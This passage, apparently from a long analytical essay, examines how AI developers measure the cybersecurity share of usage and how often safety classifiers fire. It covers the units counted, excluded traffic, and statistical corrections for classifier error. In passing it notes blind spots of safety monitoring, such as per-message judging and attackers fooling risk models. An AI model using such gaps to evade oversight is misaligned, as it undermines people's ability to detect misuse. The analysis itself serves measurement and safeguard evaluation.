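Anthropic separately measures occupational exposure, combining O\*NET tasks with usage data to estimate how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude. This measure cannot show cybersecurity's share of usage. A high figure for security analysts would mean that many of their tasks appear in Claude's traffic, but those tasks could still be a tiny part of it.

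Microsoft and OpenAI have published usage studies of their own, which Daepp and Slaughter (2026) compare in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*. Microsoft's study of Bing Copilot also used O\*NET, but it labelled the work activities that the user or the chatbot carried out. Common activities in such studies include gathering information, writing and coding. Reading about a new vulnerability would probably count as gathering information, as would comparing household appliances.

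OpenAI's study of ChatGPT sorted messages into 24 categories, which include computer programming but not cybersecurity. According to Daepp and Slaughter, practical guidance, information seeking and writing accounted for about four in five messages. A security question could fall under any of these or under programming, so the programming share is not an upper limit for cybersecurity.

| Study | What gets a label | Where security work probably lands | Can a cybersecurity share be read from it? |
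|---|---|---|---|
| Clio, 2024 | A conversation | A security cluster, or software development | No; it is not among the ten largest categories |
| Economic Index | A conversation | Tasks of security analysts, developers and other occupations | Only a partial one, by adding up tasks |
| Microsoft, Bing Copilot | An activity of the user or the chatbot | Gathering information, coding, writing | No; these activities cut across subjects |
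| OpenAI, ChatGPT | A message | Programming, information seeking or guidance | No; there is no such category |

Daepp and Slaughter classified Bing Copilot conversations by the part of life they served rather than by subject. Their categories were schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care and leisure. A question about computer viruses could therefore count as schooling for a student, paid work for an analyst or a household task for someone with an infected laptop. Two human reviewers gave the same label to only 69.8% of the conversations in a test set, even though the categories were broad. When people disagree this often, it is hard to tell a classifier's errors from real ambiguity.

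### Three shares from the same conversations

The choice of labelling rule can affect the estimated share more than the classifier's accuracy does. The following example uses 1,000 invented conversations and assumes that the classifier applies every rule without error.

| Conversations | Number | Every subject counts | Only the main subject counts | Only security analysts' tasks count, minimum cluster of 10 |
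|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users ask how to protect a company network | 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Programmers check their own code for security holes | 12 | Yes | Yes | No, a developer's task |
| Users build an app and ask one question about login security | 20 | Yes | No | No |
| Specialists take apart malware | 5 | Yes | Yes | No, too few to keep |
| Users discuss other subjects | 945 | No | No | No |
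| **Cybersecurity share** | | **5.5%** | **3.5%** | **1.8%** |

If every subject counts, 55 of the 1,000 conversations involve cybersecurity. If only the main subject counts, the 20 app builders drop out and 35 conversations remain. The occupational rule also moves the 12 programmers to another occupation and deletes the 5 malware specialists, which leaves 18 cybersecurity conversations out of 995. Even without classification errors, the highest share is about three times the lowest.

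The figure of 20 app builders is plausible because Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, which would be 100 of the 1,000 here. When every subject is counted, the shares can add up to more than 100%, because the app builders count towards both app development and cybersecurity.

A minimum cluster size is a particular problem for sensitive domains, as the example of the malware specialists shows. The rule is meant to protect people who could be identified from an unusual subject, but unusual security work may be what readers most want to know about. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. If small clusters are merged instead of deleted, as sometimes happens in Anthropic Insights, the malware conversations may remain in the data under a name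 that doesn't mention malware.

The best rule depends on the question. Counting every subject works best for estimating how many people might run into a cybersecurity safeguard, because a single question about login security could trigger a classifier. Counting only the main subject better shows why people come to Claude. The occupational rule suits research on jobs, which is the purpose of the Economic Index.

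Anthropic could measure cybersecurity use directly by asking a model the same yes-or-no question about every conversation in a sample. It has studied a single field before, in *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which analysed 207,000 research sessions to find out how scientists use Claude. Clio also had a suitable tool from the start. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude checked whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, "even if only loosely", and safety staff reviewed clusters of those that did.

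If the question were about cybersecurity instead of politics, the fraction of yes answers would be a topic share that includes the app builders. This method would need no clusters, so rare kinds of security work would count towards the total even if Anthropic never described them separately. The share would still depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the example, it would fall from 5.5% to 3.5% if the question were whether cybersecurity was the main purpose of the conversation.

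## Sessions, requests, users and the traffic that is left out

The three shares in that example all counted conversations. Counting requests or users instead can change a result by much more than a factor of three.

### From flagged requests to flagged sessions

Suppose a classifier flags each request with probability *q*, and a flag on one request makes a flag on another neither more nor less likely. The classifier leaves a single request alone with probability 1 − *q*, so it leaves all *n* requests in a session alone with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance that the session has at least one flag is therefore:

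1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The middle column below applies this formula to a classifier that flags one request in a thousand (*q* = 0.1%). The last column works backwards from a session share of 5%.

| Requests in each session | Sessions with a flag if *q* = 0.1% | Request rate that would flag 5% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (a short chat) | 0.5% | 1 in 98 |
| 50 (a long coding session) | 4.9% | 1 in 975 |
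| 500 (an agent run) | 39% | about 1 in 9,750 |

Anthropic's figure of "less than 5%" of sessions is therefore compatible with classifiers that trigger on very different shares of requests. If people mostly used Fable 5 for short chats, a rate just under 5% could mean that one request in a hundred sets off the safeguards. If they mostly used it for long agent runs, it could mean one in ten thousand.

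Real traffic mixes short and long sessions. If 90% of sessions have 5 requests and 10% are agent runs with 500, a classifier with a *q* of 0.1% flags 4.4% of sessions, and nine in ten of those are agent runs. If agent runs grow to 20% of sessions, the flagged share rises to 8.3%, even though the classifier and the rate per request stay the same.

Session lengths change in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but that the longest 0.1% of work stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

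Heloir Yan (2026), in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the launch figure "a chat number" and compared each risky call in an agent run to another roll of the dice. The formula supports this comparison. If chats and agent runs both had a 5% session rate, agents would have far fewer interruptions per call, as the last column of the table shows. The post gets this arithmetic backwards and claims that agents would have the worse experience per call. Agents may still lose more from each interruption, since it can come hours into a job.

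### Clusters, fallbacks and sub-agents

The dice comparison also overstates the risk, because real flags are not independent. Someone preparing a penetration test asks many related questions, and the classifier rereads the earlier ones with each new request. Flags therefore tend to cluster in the same sessions, which lowers the share of sessions with a flag for a given number of flags.

For example, 1,000 sessions of 50 requests each might contain 50 flagged requests, or 0.1% of all requests. If the flags were independent, they would fall in about 49 sessions, or 4.9%. If each affected session had five flags, there would be 10 such sessions, or 1%. If one session held all 50 flags, the session share would be 0.1%. When all sessions have the same length, the session share is at least the request share and at most the request share multiplied by the number of requests per session. Independent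 flags put it near the top of that range.

The lasting switch to Opus limits such clusters in Anthropic's apps, because the remaining requests never reach Fable's classifiers, but it also means that the weaker model answers many more requests. In an agent run of 500 requests with a *q* of 0.1% and independent flags, Opus would answer 107 requests on average, or 21%. The affected share of this traffic would be 0.1% when measured by blocked requests, 21% by requests Opus answers, and 39% by sessions with at least one blocked request.

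Anthropic includes Claude Code among the products where a block switches the user to Opus for the rest of the conversation. An early block in a long task would therefore move much more than the blocked step to Opus. Heloir Yan assumed that Opus would take over only for that step.

A session is hard to define when an agent hands parts of its task to sub-agents. Suppose a lead agent and nine sub-agents each send 50 requests. The job has a 39% chance of being flagged if the developer counts it as one session, but if the developer counts each agent's requests as a separate session, each session has a 4.9% chance. Counting ten sessions instead of one would therefore cut the published share by a factor of eight, even though usage is the same.

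Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had "no reliable way" to group independent API requests into sessions because it couldn't see how customers had built their agents. It therefore studied individual tool calls on the API (single actions, such as running code or editing a file) and analysed whole sessions only in Claude Code.

Four months later, it published a share of sessions for Fable without saying how it treated the API. It may have left the API out, or it may have found a partial solution, since its API fallbacks already depend on recognising later requests in the same conversation.

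### What each unit measures

The best unit depends on what the reader wants to know. The table below describes an invented week with 900 casual users and 100 programmers. Each casual user has two chats of five requests each, and each programmer has five agent runs of 200 requests each. The programmers work for ten companies, each of which has one account.

Nine casual users set off the classifier once each, and thirty programmers from eight of the companies set it off 120 times across 60 sessions. The flagged coding requests are also longer than usual, which raises their share when usage is counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process and developers charge for.

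| Unit | Flagged | Total | Share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 39 | 1,000 | 3.9% | How many people run into the safeguard? |
| Session | 69 | 2,300 | 3.0% | How often does it interrupt a piece of work? |
| Account | 17 | 910 | 1.9% | How many customers does it affect? |
| Token | 7.2 million | 2,009 million | 0.36% | How much of the processed text is in flagged requests? |
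| Request | 129 | 109,000 | 0.12% | How often does the classifier fire? |

The largest share is over thirty times the smallest, so a company that wanted to sound reassuring could say that its safeguards affect about one request in a thousand, while a critic could say with equal accuracy that they affect one user in 26.

The number of accounts is a poor measure of the number of people. In the OpenAI study *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) expected somewhat more accounts than people because some people have two. Company accounts have the opposite effect, since hundreds of employees may use one.

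A share of users also depends on the length of the period. If 0.15% of users do something in a given week, the share over a year could range from 0.15%, if the same people do it every week, to nearly 8%, if different people do it each week. A share of requests doesn't grow in this way, because a longer period adds requests to both the numerator and the denominator.

Sampling can change the unit a statistic measures even when its label stays the same. Chatterji and colleagues reported shares of messages, but their figures are closer to shares of conversations, because they drew about 1.1 million conversations at random and then one message from each. Long chats therefore had no more weight than short ones. The researchers adjusted the results to match the total number of messages on each day, but this doesn't seem to correct for the length of conversations.

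Anthropic's sample of 998,481 API tool calls is skewed in the opposite direction. The company acknowledged that the sample over-represents work with many steps, such as repeated file edits. Frequent users also have more chances to enter a sample of sessions. The about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied came from only about 235,000 people.

### OpenAI's mental-health figures

Developers rarely publish figures for the same behaviour in two units, but OpenAI did so for three risks related to mental health. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives each risk as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages. The numbers of people and messages below are calculated by applying those shares to the weekly totals in Chatterji and colleagues, which were 700 million users and 18 billion messages in July 2025.

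| Possible signs of | Weekly users | Messages | Approximate weekly numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 490,000 users; 1.8 million messages |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1 million users; 9 million messages |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1 million users; 5.4 million messages |

These figures show how strongly flags cluster. The average user sent about 26 messages a week. If signs of psychosis or mania appeared independently in 0.01% of messages, the session formula, applied to a user's week, predicts that 0.26% of users would send at least one such message. OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, so each flagged user sent nearly four flagged messages on average.

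Rounding can't explain the difference, because even 0.005% of messages, the lowest value that rounds to 0.01%, would give 0.13% of users. For emotional reliance, the formula gives 0.77% of users, but the reported figure is 0.15%, which implies about five flagged messages per flagged user.

This check doesn't work for the suicide figures because their definitions differ. The user share covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Under the broader definition, the user share would probably exceed 0.15% because it would also count people who only hinted at such thoughts.

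OpenAI presented all of these figures as initial estimates that might change materially. It warned that the conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the result. The categories also overlap, so adding up the three user shares would count some people twice.

In a footnote, OpenAI compared its detection system to a medical test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate. But OpenAI published no error rate for the system. The 71–77% agreement among clinicians reported in the same post is about the quality of ChatGPT's answers, so it can't be used to correct the shares.

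Press coverage focused on the number of people. The Decoder reported that hundreds of thousands of users were believed to be at risk each week, and that experts warned chatbots could encourage dependency and reinforce harmful thoughts. These concerns are fair, but the shares alone can't show whether ChatGPT causes distress, because a product this popular would have some users in distress anyway.

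Counts of requests and counts of sessions can both miss cases if the classifier judges one message at a time. OpenAI said in 2026 that signs of risk can be "spread across messages" in otherwise ordinary conversations. It was using summaries of earlier safety-relevant context to catch such cases, and said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. If it does, some sessions would count as sensitive even though no single request in them would.

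### From accounts to requests on Codex

OpenAI said on its help page for GPT-5.3-Codex that it planned to move from account-level to request-level cybersecurity checks "in most cases", partly because joining the trusted-access programme wouldn't suit everyone.

How a change in a safety check affects a published share depends on whether the share counts requests or accounts. Suppose 1,000 accounts send 200 requests each. Ten of a penetration tester's requests are suspicious, as is one request from each of 50 other accounts. An account-level check that reacts only to repeated signals would reroute all 200 of the tester's requests, or 0.1% of traffic. A request-level check would reroute only the 60 suspicious requests, or 0.03%. Switching from the first check to the second would cut the share of traffic rerouted by more than two-thirds but raise the share of accounts affected from 0.1% to 5.1%.

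### Traffic missing from the count

A share also depends on which traffic is in the total. The total can leave out API users, customers with zero data retention, customers who buy through cloud companies, trusted-access users and banned accounts. Each of these groups could do more or less cybersecurity work than the average user.

Chatterji and colleagues report that they covered only ChatGPT's consumer plans, leaving out business customers and the API. For their analysis of message content, they also removed banned accounts, deleted conversations, logged-out users, users who said they were under 18, and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training.

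Leaving out API traffic matters because so much programming happens there. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in a year, and the researchers suggested that programmers might have moved to the API and coding agents. If security work moved with them, its share of chat app use would have fallen even if people were doing more of it overall.

Excluding banned accounts from the sample makes the measured misuse share fall as enforcement improves. For example, if ten attackers use a service and the developer bans eight of them before drawing its sample, only two remain to be counted.

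Trusted access also removes sessions from the count, for example when verified testers move from Fable to Mythos. Suppose 40 of 1,000 sessions are flagged, and penetration testers account for 15 of the flagged sessions and 5 of the others. If the testers move to a less restricted model, 25 of the remaining 980 sessions are flagged, and the share drops from 4.0% to 2.6%. OpenAI lets enterprises request trusted access for an entire team by default, so a single approval could remove many users from the count.

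Under a zero data retention agreement, the developer agrees not to keep a customer's prompts and answers. Anthropic has still kept the results of its safety classifiers for such customers, so it could include them in a trigger share. But *Zero data retention*, an Anthropic page about Claude Code, says the company doesn't store the text after returning the answer, except where it needs to for legal reasons or to combat misuse. Analysts therefore can't later sort the sessions by subject or check whether the flags were right.

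Fable's launch figure probably included few of these customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that organisations with zero retention had to accept temporary storage to use the model. Banks, hospitals and law firms that couldn't accept this could not use it. In September, Anthropic began offering eligible customers zero retention on Fable, which may have changed the mix of users again.

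Cloud companies further complicate the count. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, Amazon or Google holds the retained data. When a customer uses Claude Platform on AWS, another Amazon product, Anthropic handles the data itself. Two companies that use Claude in the same way through Amazon could therefore have their records held in different places.

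### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic holds less of the evidence under its newest system for large companies. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced the system in September 2026, and a public beta followed in November. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

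Suppose a bank's programmers use Fable under this system. The ordinary classifiers still check each request, but the bank stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated monitoring searches a rolling window of this traffic for patterns that checking requests one at a time would miss, such as a cyberattack spread over many sessions or the use of stolen passwords.

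If the monitoring finds something, it creates a report called a Safety Case for the bank's security team. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, and that no one at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and all the data stays in its systems.

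Anthropic may still be able to count blocked requests on its own platform, but other measures become much harder. It can't easily sort the conversations by subject to calculate a topic share, because the only systems on the provider's side that can access them are those for automated safety monitoring. A misuse share requires someone to decide which flags were correct, and that person now works for the customer. Anthropic noted that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. To include their conclusions in a published figure, it would have to ask customers for them.

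Safety Cases introduce another unit, the case, which may cover a single session or hundreds of sessions across several accounts. Adding the number of cases to the number of flagged sessions would therefore produce a meaningless total.

Missing traffic can leave a wide range of possible shares. Suppose Anthropic finds that 5% of the sessions it can classify concern cybersecurity, but it can classify 70% of all sessions. If none of the remaining sessions concern cybersecurity, the overall share is 3.5%. If all of them do, it is 33.5%. Neither extreme is plausible, but if cybersecurity were twice as common in the unclassified sessions as in the classified ones, the overall share would be 6.5%.

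OpenAI is testing a similar system that would make alerts somewhat easier to count. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its Private Safety Processing gives the company the category and severity of each alert, but none of the text. OpenAI could therefore publish the number of cybersecurity alerts among these customers, but it would need the customers to tell it how many were false alarms. Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer and doesn't mention a central tally.

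### How growth lowers a share

Even with complete records, the sensitive share can fall without people making fewer sensitive requests. In the next example, programmers double their use over a year, while casual use grows more than fivefold. In both years, 20% of the programmers' sessions and 0.5% of the casual sessions are sensitive.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' sessions per week | 100,000 | 200,000 |
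| Casual sessions per week | 900,000 | 4,800,000 |
| Sensitive sessions per week | 24,500 | 64,000 |
| **Sensitive share** | **2.5%** | **1.3%** |

The share falls by almost half, but the number of sensitive sessions rises to 2.6 times its earlier level. Anyone who has to review these sessions, or who worries about the damage a few of them could do, needs to know how many there are. Readers can calculate that from a published share only if the developer also publishes the total number of sessions.

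Chatterji and colleagues found that work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of ChatGPT consumer messages between June 2024 and June 2025, while their number rose from 213 million to 716 million a day. Someone who saw only the percentages might have wrongly concluded that people were using ChatGPT less for work.

When the researchers grouped users by sign-up date, they found that most of the decline came from existing users shifting towards non-work messages, rather than from new users. The same breakdown for a cybersecurity share would show whether a fall came from an influx of casual users or from a change in what existing users did.

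## Correcting a share for classification errors and small samples

A share with a clear unit and complete traffic can still be wrong by a large factor, because the classifier behind it makes mistakes. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease, and their methods work for AI use too. They rely on three quantities:

- The **sensitivity** (Se) is the fraction of true cases that the classifier flags.
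- The **specificity** (Sp) is the fraction of all other cases that it leaves alone. The remainder, 1 − Sp, is the false positive rate.
- The **prevalence** (π) is the true share of cases. If a case means a session of real misuse, the prevalence is the misuse share.

Flagged sessions come from two sources. A fraction π of all sessions is misuse, and the classifier flags a fraction Se of those. The other 1 − π is harmless, and the classifier wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two gives the observed share *p*:

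*p* = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

Suppose a service has 100,000 sessions, 0.2% of them are misuse, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%.

| Invented sessions | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless | 2,994 | 96,806 | 99,800 |
| Total | 3,184 | 96,816 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags 3.2% of sessions, sixteen times the true misuse share. It classifies 97% of all sessions correctly, but only 190 of its 3,184 flags are correct, so its precision (the fraction of flags that are correct) is about 6%.

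When cases are rare, the false positive rate matters much more than the sensitivity. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the fraction of views that go to rule-breaking posts. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

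Similar error rates distort a share much less when cases are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) estimated how many add-ons for AI agents have security vulnerabilities. Its classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, both worse than in the example, but correcting for these errors only raised the share from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the missed vulnerabilities and the false alarms almost cancelled out. With the same error rates and a true share of 0.2%, the classifier would flag about 6% of cases.

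### Working backwards from the observed share

Solving the equation for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

π = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.03184 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.00184 / 0.92, or 0.2%, the correct answer. But the developer has to know the specificity very precisely. The next table shows what happens when the specificity changes by 0.2 percentage points either way while the observed share and the sensitivity stay fixed.

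| Assumed specificity | Share that false positives alone would produce | Corrected misuse share |
|---|---|---|
| 96.8% | 3.2% | Below zero, so reported as 0% |
| 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.20% |
| 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.42% |

The estimate is unstable because the correction subtracts the false positive rate from an observed share that is nearly equal to it. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the sensitivity were 80% instead of 95%, the corrected share would be 0.24%.

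Reviewers would have to label about 28,000 harmless sessions to measure a specificity of 97% to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Researchers often have far fewer labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI-written peer reviews, used the same correction to estimate how often two reviews raise similar points. The study measured its classifier's specificity on 94 pairs, of which the classifier classified 91 (96.8%) correctly. The researchers set the corrected share to zero whenever the observed share was below 3.2%. The share of sessions flagged in the invented example, also 3.2%, is almost exactly at that cutoff.

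A published estimate therefore needs an interval that includes the uncertainty about the error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give one for language models that grade other models' answers. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance:

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + π²·Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

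Here *n* is the number of sessions that the classifier has judged, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful sessions with a human label. The first term shrinks as traffic grows and is almost zero for a large service. The other two shrink only when people label more sessions. With 5,000 harmless and 200 harmful labeled sessions, the interval in the example runs from zero to about 0.7%. Nearly all of this width comes from the harmless sessions. For a fixed number of labels, the formula gives the narrowest interval when there are almost 400 harmless labeled sessions for every harmful one.

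At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues report the uncorrected share by default. They correct it once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the machine labels drift too far from human ones. In the invented example, the false positive rate is 94% of the measured share, well above that threshold.

The error rates must also be for the same unit, such as requests or sessions, as the share they correct. By the session formula, a specificity of 99.9% per request falls to about 95% for sessions of 50 requests, so anyone who corrects a share of sessions with the per-request figure will greatly overestimate misuse.

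Changing the model can also invalidate old error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that researchers can reuse a judge's measured error rates for a new model only if the judge behaves the same way on both. That condition is doubtful for Anthropic's safeguards, because their first stage reads the internal activations of the model it protects.

### What a trigger share can say by itself

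Outsiders usually know the observed share but neither error rate. They can still set limits on the misuse share, because neither true positives nor false positives can exceed the total number of flags. The misuse share can be at most *p*/Se. If Fable 5's classifiers trigger in 5% of sessions and have a sensitivity of 95%, misuse in the domains they cover occurs in at most 5.3% of sessions. The lower limit is zero, since false positives could account for every flag.

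The upper limit depends on the classifier catching most of the misuse. With a sensitivity of 20%, the limit would be 25% of sessions. Some detectors are that weak. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, found that an AI judge detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can't help in that case, because there is no signal to correct.

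A low trigger share is better evidence that a classifier rarely interrupts harmless users. If the classifier fires in under 5% of sessions and misuse is rare, it wrongly flags at most about 5% of harmless sessions. The Hacker News (2026) interpreted the launch figure this way, noting that because the figure includes blocks of actual misuse, it puts an upper limit on total disruption but doesn't measure the false positive rate.

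Changes in a trigger share can be more informative than its level. If the error rates stay fixed, the false positive part cancels when you subtract one share from another, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows for classifiers in drug discovery. The difference between the observed shares is then the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, or 0.92 in the example. But fixed error rates are a strong assumption when the harmless traffic changes too.

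### Error rates that developers have published

Developers have published some error rates for their safety classifiers, mostly from test sets. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful figure from live traffic, for an Anthropic system that guards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system ran in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Its first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

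Cunningham and colleagues define this 0.05% as the proportion of all queries refused, which makes it a trigger share. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post about the same work, calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate. The two would be equal only if every flag were wrong. The mistake makes little difference here, because a trigger share this low already implies a specificity of at least about 99.95% per query. But the figure doesn't show how many people were asking for help with weapons, only that the classifier caught such requests in between 0% and 0.05% of queries.

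The blog post also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design for comparison, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. Compared with that version, 0.05% is a drop of only about a third.

Test sets with known labels give a classifier's error rates, but these rates depend heavily on the questions in the set. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's original system, reports a false positive rate of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, which are at graduate level. The same classifier would therefore have a much lower specificity on a service with many professional chemists than on one full of school pupils.

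Anthropic reports that the cyber classifiers for Fable 5.1 saturate its test of harmful requests, meaning they flag practically all of the examples. They may catch a smaller share of real attackers, who can look for requests unlike any in the test. Even for similar requests, a perfect score leaves some uncertainty about the miss rate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) accounts for this by giving each error rate a probability distribution, so a judge with no observed misses is still assigned some chance of missing a case.

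Anthropic also measured how often the classifiers block real sessions in which people search for vulnerabilities. It sampled these sessions from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, and a language model labelled them, as in its test on defensive sessions. The sample is closer to normal use than a test set, but it excludes sessions the probes missed, so the measured rates apply only to flagged traffic.

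OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores of 82.8% and 81.3% on two public test sets for the company's internal safety reasoner, a model that checks content against written policies. F1 combines sensitivity and precision into one number, so it can't supply the separate sensitivity and specificity needed to correct a share. It also changes with prevalence. The classifier in the example would score 96% on a test set in which half the sessions were misuse, but only 11% on traffic in which 0.2% were.

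| Classifier | What the developer measured | Live traffic? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original weapons classifiers | False positive rate on chemistry questions | No | 1.50% on MMLU; 26.05% on GPQA |
| Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers | All flagged queries, right or wrong | Yes | 0.05% |
| Anthropic's cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1 | Sensitivity on harmful examples | No | Practically all flagged |
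| OpenAI's internal safety reasoner | F1 score | No | 82.8% and 81.3% |

The Rogan–Gladen estimator needs both a sensitivity and a specificity from live traffic, and none of these rows contains both. Product updates sometimes provide a rough substitute. Anthropic's August update cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%. If it removed only false positives, at most about 15% of the earlier fallbacks were correct.

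### Labelling flagged and unflagged sessions

A developer that holds the records can avoid most of these problems by having people check a sample of its own traffic. Two-phase sampling is more efficient than a simple random sample, in which reviewers would find only about two cases of misuse in every 1,000 sessions. The classifier first sorts all sessions into flagged and unflagged, and reviewers then label a random sample from each group.

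The misuse rate in each sample then counts in proportion to the size of its group:

π = *W*f·*a*f + *W*u·*a*u

*W*f and *W*u are the flagged and unflagged shares of all sessions, *a*f and *a*u are the fractions of the two samples that reviewers label as misuse, and *n*f and *n*u are the sample sizes. The variance of the estimated misuse share is *W*f²·*a*f(1 − *a*f)/*n*f + *W*u²·*a*u(1 − *a*u)/*n*u.

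In the invented service, suppose reviewers label 1,000 flagged sessions and 10,000 unflagged ones. They find 60 cases of misuse among the flagged sessions and none among the unflagged. Multiplying the share of sessions that are flagged (3.184%) by the misuse rate among them (6%) gives an estimate of 0.19%, close to the true 0.2%. Counting only sampling error in the flagged group, the estimate ranges from about 0.14% to 0.24%.

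The variance formula gives zero uncertainty for the unflagged group, which is too low because the classifier missed 10 sessions in this example and the reviewers happened not to draw any of them. A shortcut called the rule of three gives a more sensible limit. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding no cases in *n* sessions is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*, or 0.03% for 10,000 sessions.

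Misuse could therefore raise the total by as much as 0.03% of all sessions, giving a rough outer range of 0.14% to 0.27%. This is much narrower than the range from zero to 0.4% in the specificity table, even though reviewers labelled 11,000 sessions instead of 28,000. The calculation no longer uses the classifier's specificity, because reviewers have checked directly how many of its flags are correct.

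The developer shouldn't save money by checking only flagged sessions, because without labels from unflagged ones it couldn't say how much misuse its classifier had missed. Here, the 10,000 labels from unflagged sessions show that the classifier probably missed no more than 29 cases, compared with about 191 that it caught, so its sensitivity was probably at least 87%. If the developer had labeled only 300 unflagged sessions and found no misuse, the upper limit on the misuse share in that group would be 1%, or five times the true misuse share.

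Pinterest uses a finer version of this method. Its system is more likely to select posts with more views and with higher risk scores from the company's safety models. It gives posts that were more likely to be selected less weight to keep the estimate unbiased. Dobi and colleagues report that violations were 6 to 11 times more common in samples that used risk scores than in samples based on views alone.

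Sampling risky posts more often helps only up to a point. In a simulation, using the unmodified risk scores narrowed the interval by about 46%. Tilting the sample much more strongly towards risky posts widened it again, by a factor of 2.9, because a few violations with low scores then carried enormous weight. Similarly, an AI session in which an attacker fools the risk model is unlikely to be sampled, but shifts the estimate a lot if it is.

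### Combining machine labels with human labels

Human reviewers are expensive, so a developer may want a language model to label most of the sample. Pinterest does this, and Dobi and colleagues report that it cut the cost per label by about 95%. Before introducing a new measure, Pinterest checks the model's labels against the majority vote of three human reviewers, and it keeps sending a random subsample to human reviewers afterwards.

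Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a way to combine the two kinds of labels. A model labels a large amount of traffic, people label a small random sample, and the difference between model and people in the sample corrects the large count:

π = machine share in all traffic − (machine share in the sample − human share in the sample)

For example, suppose a language model classifies a million sessions and flags 0.28% of them as misuse. Experts then review a random 5,000 of those sessions. The model flagged 14 of the 5,000 and the experts flag 10, so the model overcounts by 4 in 5,000, or 0.08 percentage points. Subtracting this from 0.28% gives a corrected estimate of 0.20%.

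The uncertainty in the interval comes from two variances. The variance of the machine labels is divided by the number of sessions in the large set, so with a million labels it adds very little. The variance of the disagreements between the model and people is divided by the size of the smaller sample, so it adds little only if they rarely disagree.

A refinement called PPI++ uses the machine labels only as much as they deserve:

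π = human share in the sample + λ·(machine share in all traffic − machine share in the sample)

If λ is 0, the machine labels have no effect, and if λ is 1, the result is ordinary PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased. With a well-chosen λ, it is at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

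*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. The next table applies the paper's variance formulas to the invented service, with 5,000 random human labels and practically unlimited machine labels. It compares the safety classifier with a more careful language model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

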